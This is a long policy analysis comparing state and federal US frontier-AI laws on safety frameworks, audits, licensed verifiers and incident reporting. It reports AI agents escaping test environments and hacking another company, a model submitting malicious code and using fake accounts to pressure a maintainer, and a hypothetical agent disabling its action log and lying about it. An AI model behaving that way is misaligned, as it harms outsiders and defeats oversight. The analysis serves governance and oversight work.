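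The FRONTIER Act compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, so a very useful model can pass the test with poor safeguards. The model in the table passes in both columns, so the test does not require the safeguard, even though the safeguard costs $1 billion and prevents $90 billion in expected harm. A duty of reasonable care almost certainly would require it, because courts in negligence cases often ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent.

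A verifier might avoid this result by insisting on a margin of safety. The definition requires mitigation adequate to "ensure" that benefits outweigh risk, and nobody can be sure of that with estimates this rough. Federal rules could also require developers to adopt any safeguard that costs much less than the harm it prevents. It would be simpler for Congress to put that requirement in the definition.

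Another weakness is that the numbers are hard to estimate reliably. In the example, the model fails once the chance of a pandemic exceeds 2%, but no existing test can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented disaster from a 3% chance. The estimate of benefits would come mostly from the company, which has an incentive to inflate it. Defenders can fairly reply that someone has to make this judgment anyway, and that a verifier's written reasons are better than an unstated guess by the company's executives. But this supports using the test as a guide more than treating a narrow pass as proof of safety.

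The bill also doesn't specify whose benefits count, or what baseline to measure them against. Customers and shareholders would receive much of the $200 billion, while a pandemic would kill people who had never used the model. If a rival already sold a model that was almost as good, the extra benefit of releasing this one might be only $5 billion. The model would then fail the test, since its expected cost would still be $100 billion. A verifier could use either figure for the benefits, so the result would depend on which one they chose.

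Judging each model separately can also miss the combined risk. If ten companies each released a model with an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic, the chance of at least one pandemic would be almost 10%. Every model could pass even if few voters would accept the total risk to the country.

Still, a standard that ignored benefits would be hard to defend. Governments allow dams above cities because the power and water are worth a small risk of collapse. A model that speeds up vaccine research might prevent more deaths than it risks causing, so banning it for any measurable danger could lead to more deaths. The definition also leaves room for caution about the worst outcomes, since it requires verifiers to consider probability and magnitude but does not require them to multiply the two.

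The FRONTIER Act does not clearly require a developer to meet the standard. If a verifier found a company's safeguards inadequate, it would recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do about them. The verifier would then give an opinion on whether that response was adequate. But the bill's list of violations that can lead to a fine does not include failing to meet the standard. The bill does direct the under secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", which might create a duty to meet it. But only verifiers hold licenses under the bill, so a company could argue that those rules apply to verifiers alone. Congress should specify whether developers must meet the standard or only get an outside opinion on whether they do.

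### How SB 53 has worked since January 2026

There is no official count of California's frameworks because companies publish them on their own websites and do not have to file them with the state. Some companies treat an existing safety policy as their framework, while Anthropic wrote a separate document. The duty to comply applies only to the framework, so a company can keep its more ambitious promises in another document that the state cannot enforce under that duty.

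The first public accusation under California's new AI safety law came within six weeks. In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, described it as the first OpenAI model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the Preparedness Framework, the company's safety policy (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that this level required safeguards against the model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and accused OpenAI of releasing the model without them.

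OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and the judgment of its own experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify that wording in the safety report it published with the model.

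Critics did not accept this. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that was one of SB 53's sponsors, wrote that the framework did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks independently. It argued that OpenAI should in any case have clarified its rules before the release.

The dispute shows that a company's duty to follow its own framework is weak if the company can decide what the framework means after a problem arises. SB 53's good-faith exception does not help OpenAI here, because it covers misleading statements, not the duty to comply. A court would have to interpret the framework for itself. If the later explanation changed the rules, OpenAI also had to publish the modified framework and justify the change within 30 days.

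California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has apparently not taken public action over GPT-5.3-Codex. His office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires companies to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

Bonta acted more forcefully after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July, opening a formal investigation in August and serving the company with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Meanwhile, OpenAI asked California for more regulation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

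Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that hundreds of the company's agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted it. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of having "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

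These last two accusations closely match duties in SB 53, but the heading of the complaint cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices in general, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case. The older laws also let Bonta argue that the testing itself was unsafe. Under SB 53, he would have to show that OpenAI had broken its framework, missed a disclosure or misled people about catastrophic risk, and a hack that killed nobody and cost far less than $1 billion may not involve such a risk.

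Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. If Bonta wins the public nuisance claim, California will have a way to demand safer testing from AI companies even when they have fully followed their frameworks.

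## Outside audits and licensed verifiers

An outside auditor of an AI company can check whether the company followed its own safety framework, or judge whether the framework was good enough. Suppose a framework allows staff to test a new model on computers with a weak barrier to the internet, and the model escapes during a test. An auditor who checks only compliance would find that the staff followed the rules, while one who judges the framework would ask why it allowed such a weak barrier.

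Illinois requires only the compliance check. The FRONTIER Act would require it for large developers and add a continuing assessment of adequacy for very large ones.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year from 1 January 2028, and a company that qualifies later has 90 days to hire its first. The bill sets no date for finishing the audit, so the first reports may not appear until 2029. Its requirement to publish a safety framework also starts on 1 January 2028, although companies covered by California's law should already have one.

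The auditor checks compliance with the whole section of the law on frameworks and disclosure, which includes the transparency reports, the summaries of risk from internal use and the ban on misleading statements. An auditor might therefore have to ask whether an executive misled an audience at a conference about a model's dangers. The auditor does not have to judge the company's safeguards. A framework must describe how the company reviews whether they are adequate, so the auditor can confirm that the review took place without agreeing with its result.

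Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make any payment depend on the findings. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace one it considers too strict. The audit provision does not require the company to change auditors after some years, and does not clearly stop an auditor from selling it other services. Congress imposed stricter rules on the auditors of public companies in 2002, after the Enron accounting scandal, barring them from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and requiring them to rotate the partner in charge.

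An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with experts in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but nobody has yet agreed on any for frontier AI, so two auditors could examine the same company in very different depth and both plausibly claim to have met the requirement.

The company must give the auditor all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published with redactions. The company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run the model. An auditor could argue that a model counts as "materials", but it would be harder to argue that interviews do.

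In a signed report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of the framework have real power. This partly makes up for a gap in the framework rules, which do not require a company to give anyone the power to delay a release.

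Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the law entitles them only to the redacted version, though they might obtain the rest through an investigation. The company must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

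SB 315 does not require the company to adopt the auditor's recommendations. The audit's main legal effect is to give the attorney general evidence, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate version from May, also listed skipping the audit among the violations punishable by a fine.

An audit would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI and its critics interpreted the same sentence of the company's framework differently. An auditor could have looked at internal documents from before the release to see how OpenAI's staff had understood that sentence. But the findings might have come almost a year after the release.

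### Why California and New York have no audit

SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, in terms that Illinois later followed closely. After the veto, the legislature dropped a similar duty from SB 53. Early drafts of New York's RAISE Act also required a yearly audit, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025. The 2026 rewrite followed SB 53, so it did not restore the audit.

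Legislators probably waited to require audits mainly because of industry opposition. *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill*, a summary by the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary, describes the audit as the part of SB 315 that remained contentious among some industry groups. The shortage of qualified auditors was another reason to wait.

California and New York require large developers to disclose how much they used outside evaluators, but don't require them to use any. Companies that operate in all three states will still need an Illinois audit, and because they must publish the report online, people in California and New York will be able to read it too.

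Illinois has also tried to keep weaker federal rules from replacing its audit requirement. The state will let companies comply with a federal regime instead of its own law, but Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that this regime must include independent audits. California and New York have no such condition.

### The two layers of the FRONTIER Act

According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the June discussion draft would have required large developers to hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) every six months, both to check their compliance with the law and to assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The July bill separates these two jobs and limits the adequacy assessment to the largest companies.

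| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must pay for it | Large developers | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Main question | Did the company follow its framework and the disclosure rules? | Did the company follow its framework? | Are the safeguards good enough? |
| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
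| Government license | No | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed access | Materials | Materials, staff and systems | Materials, staff and systems |
| Special protection from lawsuits | No | No | Almost complete |

The compliance audit provision uses much of Illinois's wording, including the ban on financial interests and on payment that depends on the result. Its scope is narrower, because the auditor checks only the framework, but the auditor gets better access. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives is inconsistent about whether the Commerce Department would see an unredacted audit report. One provision gives the department access to a redacted report, but another requires companies to send it an unredacted copy of anything they redact before publishing.

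A very large developer would need both an auditor and an IVO, and the bill doesn't specify whether one firm could do both jobs. An IVO that had already found a company compliant might be reluctant to report that the same company's safeguards were poor. On the other hand, two firms would both have to learn the same complicated systems, and few people can do that.

The assessments would start much later than the audits. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the Commerce Department would have until late August to write the licensing rules, and large developers would have to hire compliance auditors by March 2028. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the department licensed the first one with room for a client. If that happened in January 2028, they would have until January 2029, and the first report might not arrive until that summer. The bill sets no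 deadline for the first license, so if no applicant qualified, the assessments would never start.

### One assessment from start to finish

Suppose an IVO finds that users can easily get around a company's filter against questions about nerve agents. It sends its report to the company and the under secretary of commerce on the same day, so the company cannot ask for a softer version before the government sees it. The report must describe the weakness, recommend corrections and disclose any limits on the IVO's access.

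By 15 March, the company must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do. The IVO then has seven days, until 22 March at the latest, to give a signed opinion on whether that is adequate. By 31 March, the company must send the under secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If officials think the company has redacted too much, they can ask the under secretary to review the redactions within 30 days.

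The IVO must report again by 1 September, or sooner if it thinks the risks require it. In the meantime, the company can keep selling the model and release a new one, because the bill does not require an IVO to approve models before release.

A faster procedure applies if new information undermines an earlier report. If the IVO decides in May that the corrected filter no longer works, it has seven days to send a supplemental report. The company then has seven days to reply, the IVO has seven more to give its opinion, and the under secretary must receive both within 21 days after the company receives the report. The duty to publish covers only the regular reports, so the public might not learn about the problem until the next one. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident.

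If the IVO determines that inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary can then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours run from the IVO's determination, so an IVO that spent three weeks confirming a suspicion could still meet the deadline. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending", which gives an IVO little help in deciding when to stop investigating and refer the matter.

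The assessment also covers models that a company uses only internally, which is a real advantage over the public transparency reports.

### Licenses and lawsuits

To get a license, an applicant must submit a plan that describes its tests and methods, its procedure for recommending corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and any subcontractors. The under secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate to "ensure" that the models the applicant assesses reach acceptable levels of mitigation. The bill uses this standard to test whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. No applicant could meet a strict reading of "ensure", because an IVO can recommend a better filter but cannot make the company install it.

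The bill leaves the details of independence to federal rules. It bans compliance auditors from having financial interests and from receiving payments that depend on the result, but it does not extend these bans to IVOs. The rules would presumably add them. They would also have to specify how an IVO can be independent of the AI industry when its main customers are AI companies.

The under secretary would have to revoke an IVO's license if its plan was misleading, if it failed to follow the plan in an important way, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had found the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the company failed to make.

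An IVO would therefore have a strong reason to report every weakness it found, since having warned a company would protect its license if the company ignored the warning. Its reports might include long lists of trivial recommendations, but these would do far less harm than a missed danger. A more serious problem is that if there are only two or three IVOs, officials may hesitate to revoke one's license because the others might not be able to take on its clients.

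The threat of losing the license matters more because victims could rarely sue. A licensed IVO would be immune from all federal and state claims for losses from a catastrophic risk that materialized in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct", a term taken from the law that protects makers of vaccines and drugs during public health emergencies. Under that law, the wrongdoer must have intended to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that there was no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk of harm that would very probably outweigh any benefit.

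Suppose an IVO carelessly skips a test that its plan required and reports that a model is safe. The model then helps someone carry out an attack that kills 400 people and destroys $2 billion of property. The property owners could not recover anything from the IVO. The victims' families would have to prove that the IVO's misconduct was willful, not just careless, by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil cases. They could not demand the IVO's internal documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss, even though those documents might be the only proof of what the IVO knew.

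Immunity could weaken the incentive to be careful. Financial auditors keep detailed records of their work partly because investors can sue them. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly making material misstatements, but the fines listed in the same section apply only to developers. A dishonest IVO would risk losing its license and possibly prosecution under the general law against lying to federal officials.

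Supporters can answer that without immunity there might be no IVOs. A claim for hundreds of billions of dollars after a pandemic would bankrupt any auditing firm, and insurers would be unlikely to cover it. The immunity also doesn't protect the developer, which is far richer and has more control over the model. This is a good argument for limiting an IVO's liability, but not for removing nearly all of it. Congress could cap damages, for example at ten times the IVO's fees, or give immunity only to IVOs that had followed their approved plans. Either rule would still expose the careless IVO in the example to damages.

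### The case for private verifiers

Fathom (2026), which campaigns for independent verification, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as the most complete federal framework for it so far. The main argument for this approach is that AI changes faster than regulations can. An official test for dangerous biological knowledge might be out of date within months. Competing verifiers could keep improving their tests, and the government could revoke the licenses of those that fell behind. Private firms can also pay more than federal agencies, which helps them recruit people who would otherwise work for AI companies.

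The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) notes that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside firms that the companies select. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise, but it remains "notoriously difficult" to design tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Even an honest, independent verifier can approve a dangerous model if the test is poor.

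Early versions of Virginia's SB 384 would also have licensed IVOs, but the version enacted in 2026 only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how such a system might develop, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

### The shortage of auditors and the problem of who pays

Very few organizations can do this work yet. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for a federal law, states that a pool of qualified auditors "does not meaningfully exist today". Specialist groups such as METR and Apollo Research already test models for some leading companies, but testing one model for a few weeks is a much smaller job than continuously assessing a company.

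The best reply to this objection is that a legal duty to hire auditors would create demand for them. The White House may create some of that demand sooner. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If the companies comply, auditors will have a year of experience before the Illinois duty begins. But the short deadline favors auditors who are available now, and a company in a hurry may choose a firm it already knows.

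Payment is the harder problem, because there are few potential clients. If an IVO has three clients that each pay $20 million a year, and one leaves after a harsh report, the IVO loses a third of its revenue. A large accounting firm with thousands of clients risks much less by offending one of them.

Good evidence that this matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and subject to spot checks. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. AI safety is much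 harder to measure than pollution, so spot checks might work less well, but vaguer measurements also make it easier for an auditor to favor a client.

Khan suggests rotating auditors and having someone other than the company select them. Under Representative Trahan's November 2026 revisions to the FRONTIER Act, the government would reportedly assign evaluators, who would be guaranteed access. A company could then no longer choose a lenient IVO, although it could still pay the IVO's fees. The July bill limits evaluators' access to what is "reasonably necessary", so the guarantee would matter most if it settled disputes over what that phrase covers.

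An auditor's independence is also of little use if the company has kept poor records. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time of the events. A financial auditor can trace a payment through invoices and bank statements from the day it was made. The bill requires companies to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years. But its audit and assessment provisions do not require them to record their reasons for releasing a model at the time they decide, so an auditor who asks months later may get a tidied-up explanation.

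### Should the government do the assessments?

The government could also assess the companies itself. Khan compares the proposed verifiers with the private assessors in FedRAMP, the federal program that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Private assessors make sense there because there are too many services for the government to assess. Khan argues that with only about five frontier developers, government assessors might start work sooner and be easier to keep independent. They could also work more closely with classified information about weapons, which a private firm would need clearances to see.

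*A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), similarly proposes that the government do the first assessments, because no private market for them exists yet, and gradually transfer the work to approved private firms if a healthy market develops. The government would always keep the power to act when those firms failed.

Government assessors would have weaknesses too. They would need the same scarce experts, many of whom work for AI companies and could return to them. Khan notes that this makes recusal rules and cooling-off periods important. An administration might also press its staff to go easy on a favored company or find fault with a critic. Private verifiers would be only partly protected from such pressure, because the official who grants and revokes their licenses is a political appointee.

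For the few companies in the top tier, the argument for starting with government assessors is stronger. Government assessment does not depend on a market that may take years to develop, and it avoids the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment exposed. Private firms could meanwhile do the yearly compliance audits, which require less judgment and less secret information. The July version of the FRONTIER Act leaves both jobs to private firms. The under secretary could order a new assessment to check an IVO's findings, but a licensed IVO would do that too, so officials would still need their own technical staff to judge which IVO to believe.

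## Which incidents and warnings must reach the government

Because a yearly audit may uncover a problem months after it happened, the three state laws require every frontier developer, large or small, to report critical safety incidents to the state. Large developers must also send regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, and California and Illinois protect employees who warn about risks.

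### Four kinds of incident in the state laws

SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines a critical safety incident as any of the following:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorized changes to or copying of them, that "results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
- loss of control of a frontier model "causing death or bodily injury";
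- a frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Deception does not count if it happens during a test designed to bring it out. New York and Illinois use the same definition. Gluck adds loss of property to the loss-of-control item, but the statute mentions only death and bodily injury.

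The injury does not have to be serious. If a model escaped its developer's control and caused a laboratory accident that broke a technician's wrist, the developer would have to report it. If the model instead destroyed $900 million worth of data, the developer probably would not have to, because the loss is below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk.

The rule on stolen weights is the weakest part of the definition. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a company's strongest model, none of the three laws would require a report until the theft resulted in a death or injury. By then the thieves might have had the model for a year. The company might also never learn that its stolen model had contributed to an injury abroad.

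Deception is the only item that requires no harm. Suppose an agent that writes software for its developer switches off the log of its actions, then tells the engineers that the log is still running. It has deceived the developer to get around monitoring, but the developer must still decide whether this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no baseline for measuring the increase. A cautious company would report the lie because a model that hides its actions could hide something worse. Another might conclude that the agent was only trying to finish its task faster and decide not to report it, in which case the state would probably never learn of it.

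Two earlier bills, SB 1047 and the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act, would have required reports of some incidents even if no one was injured. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a theft of model weights or a critical failure of controls that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### How the federal definition changed

The June 2026 discussion draft of the Great American AI Act dropped the requirement that a reportable incident cause actual harm, but left out deception, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company would have had to report stolen weights even if nobody had used them yet, but not an agent that lied about its log, unless that counted as a loss of control.

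In July, the FRONTIER Act restored deception as a critical safety incident, in almost the same words as the state laws, and kept the draft's broader approach to the other incidents. Under the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights or any "loss of control of such model" is a critical safety incident. Only the item on catastrophic risk still requires harm.

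The bill does not define loss of control. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a July 2026 commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the phrase as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, and recommends a definition that would remove the ambiguity. This interpretation is the most natural one, but a company could argue that it had not lost control of a model it could switch off at any moment.

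A definition this broad will produce some trivial reports. Read literally, the bill would require one whenever an employee opened a file of model weights without the right permission. But the number of reports would probably be manageable. A small office could read a short report on each of the 80-odd losses of control alleged in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. If there were many more, officials could ask for reports of serious incidents within days and a quarterly list of minor ones.

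Mandatory reports could also harm training. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that a company can reduce escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by accidentally training it to attempt them only when nobody is watching. A company can penalize only the misbehavior it detects, so training may favor models that hide it better. Outsiders would see fewer reports in either case. This danger is real, but companies already have reasons to train away embarrassing behavior, and officials would at least have a record from the years when models were still easy to catch.

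The revisions that Representative Trahan proposed in November 2026 would extend the definition to near misses, incidents affecting critical infrastructure, and incidents that a developer should have known about. In a near miss, for example, a firewall might stop a model from copying its own weights to an outside server. The developer never lost control, but other companies would learn from the attempt what to guard against.

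The last of these additions, a "should have known" rule, closes a loophole in every current text. Those texts require a company to report only what it has discovered or has good reason to believe, so a company can reduce what it must report by monitoring its models less. According to the California attorney general, OpenAI learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only from the victim. The rule would let officials ask why OpenAI had not detected the attack itself.

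Aviation has long collected reports of near misses. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that people who promptly volunteer them are almost always immune from discipline, which removes a reason to hide mistakes. Neither the state laws nor the FRONTIER Act offers AI companies anything similar. In Illinois, the report goes straight to the attorney general, who can sue the company, so the company's lawyers will tend to read the definition of a reportable incident narrowly. A near-miss rule would work better if it limited the use of prompt reports as evidence.

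### Three incidents from 2026

Several events in 2026 show how much the difference between the state and federal definitions matters. Only California's law was in force at the time, but the table applies all the texts as if they were all in force, on the assumption that each model was large enough to count as a frontier model.

| Event | Three state laws | Great American AI Act | FRONTIER Act | FRONTIER Act with Trahan's revisions |
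|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models leave a test environment (July) | Only if they deceived OpenAI | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| An Anthropic model attacks a software project during a British government test (July) | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| An OpenAI research model gains limited internet access (September) | Only if it deceived OpenAI | Probably | Probably | Almost certainly |

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into another company's systems. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so SB 53 required OpenAI to report the incident only if the models used deception. Escaping through a software flaw is not deceptive in itself, but disguising the activity to evade OpenAI's monitoring probably is. SB 53 excludes deception during tests designed to elicit it, but that exclusion would not cover a test of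 hacking skill. The state would still have to show that the deception increased catastrophic risk.

These questions matter much less under the FRONTIER Act, because the escape itself probably counts as a loss of control. In a July press release from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, a supporter called the escape "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The public first heard about it from the victim, Hugging Face, which published its account five days before OpenAI did, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

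The British case is different because someone other than the developer was running the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had given an Anthropic model access to the internet. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

The model clearly deceived the maintainer, but the state laws count only deception against the developer, and the maintainer had no connection with Anthropic. This is odd, because a model that lies to strangers to attack them seems at least as alarming as one that lies to its own engineers. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether the incident must be reported depends on whether anyone lost control of the model. The model did not break out, since the testers had connected it to the internet, but it used the connection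 in a way that no responsible tester would have approved. Even if this was a loss of control, Anthropic would be the one required to report it, and the deadline would run from when Anthropic learned the facts. The institute has no duty to report under any of the texts, though it could use the channels open to the public.

In September, an OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet, which led the company to pause some of its work. The model was unreleased, but every text covers models in internal use. Whether the incident must be reported depends on how the model got access. If engineers had left a connection open by mistake and the model simply used it, the state laws would not require a report, because the model deceived no one. Under the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI could argue that limited access that it could cut off was not a loss of control. The near-miss rule would make that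 argument much less useful.

None of the three events was clearly reportable under the state laws, although at least two worried the companies or testers enough to investigate and publish their findings. This is strong evidence that the injury requirement is too strict for digital incidents, in which a model can do a lot before it physically injures anyone.

### Deadlines and recipients

| | Usual deadline | When it starts | Who receives the report |
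|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovery of the incident | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | 72 hours | A determination or a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | 72 hours | A reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Great American AI Act | 15 days | Discovery | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
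| FRONTIER Act | 72 hours | A reasonable belief | Under secretary of commerce for AI security |

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter as much as how many days it allows. Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, engineers find good evidence that they have lost control of a model and that it has injured a hospital patient. They confirm this on 11 March. In Illinois, the report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March. In California, the company has until 26 March if "discovering" the incident means confirming it.

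New York nearly adopted California's rule. Governor Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, but legislators secured the 72-hour deadline and the reasonable-belief test, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The federal sponsors made the same change between June and July 2026. A company that reports within 72 hours will often get some details wrong, but all three states and the FRONTIER Act let it amend the report later. From January 2027, a company that operates in all three states will in practice have to meet the 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 15 days.

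If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. But under the state laws, a loss of control is not a critical safety incident until it has injured someone. If an agent took over the controls of a chemical plant and was about to release a toxic gas, the 24-hour rule would not clearly apply until someone was injured, unless the agent had also deceived its developer. The company would presumably call the police anyway, but the law should require it to.

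The FRONTIER Act fixes that problem but may create another. It requires a report to the under secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the rule on imminent danger, which mentions only a law enforcement agency. On a strict reading, reports of the most urgent incidents would go to a local police department and not to the federal office set up to understand them. Illinois avoids the ambiguity by stating the two duties separately.

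The recipients reflect different ideas about what the reports are for. California and Illinois send them to agencies that prepare for earthquakes, floods and attacks. New York sends them to its regulator of banks and insurers, which already receives reports of cyberattacks from banks within 72 hours. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the regulator may share AI incident reports with other agencies, including the attorney general. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every report directly, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). Under both federal texts, state attorneys general could also opt in to receive reports. The June draft named CAISI, the Commerce Department office that tests AI models, as the federal recipient, but the July bill replaced it with a new official.

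The reports can be very short. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what New York requires: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" of the incident, and whether the incident involved internal use. California requires the same four items. Neither state requires the company to explain the cause or describe what it has done to prevent a repeat.

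The FRONTIER Act would let officials demand more details by regulation, but it would not give them investigators. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* contrasts this with aviation, where a confidential office collects reports and the separate National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes and can demand evidence. Under the Act, officials would depend on what a company chose to tell them unless it was large enough for an outside assessment. California's law has no special investigators either, but Bonta's subpoena to OpenAI shows that a state attorney general can use general powers to get documents.

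### What the public learns

California and Illinois exempt incident reports from their public records laws, for good reasons. A report might describe an unrepaired weakness that others could exploit, and a company might write less candidly if it expected the report to become public.

The FRONTIER Act is less consistent. It calls the reports confidential and limits access to officials who need to know, but its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, covers only material from the outside assessments. If someone requested an incident report, the government would have to rely on a general exemption, such as the one for confidential business information, to withhold it.

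The public will instead see yearly summaries without names. California's first is due from 1 January 2027, New York's from 2028 and Illinois's by 1 January 2029. The FRONTIER Act would require one for Congress and the president by January 2028. Until California publishes its first summary, there is no official count of the reports it has received since SB 53 took effect.

Even that count will be hard to interpret. If California reports no incidents, it could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies missed what did happen, or that events like the July escape fell outside the definition. Because so few companies are covered, almost any useful detail would identify the one involved even with names removed, so officials may publish little more than a number. They could make the count more informative by listing how many reports fell under each part of the definition.

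### Regular summaries of internal risk

Officials could learn some of what incident reports leave out from large developers' summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, New York's new office must set up two reporting channels, one for these summaries and one for incidents. A company might mention an attempted escape inside its own laboratory in such a summary, even if no one was injured.

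The usual interval between reports is three months, but a company can set another "reasonable schedule". In California, it only has to tell the Office of Emergency Services the schedule in writing. The version of SB 315 published by the Illinois General Assembly before final passage requires the agency to agree to the schedule, and the FRONTIER Act also requires official approval. A company that wanted to report once a year could therefore do so more easily in California, though the state could challenge a schedule that was clearly too slow for the pace of the company's research.

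California requires a company to send the state a summary of "any assessment" it has made. If a company's safety framework requires assessing internal use only once a model reaches some high level of ability, the state might receive nothing about the months before that. The summaries are also the company's own account of its risks. They are most useful to an official who can compare several and ask why one company found a danger that its rivals did not mention.

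### Protection for employees who speak up

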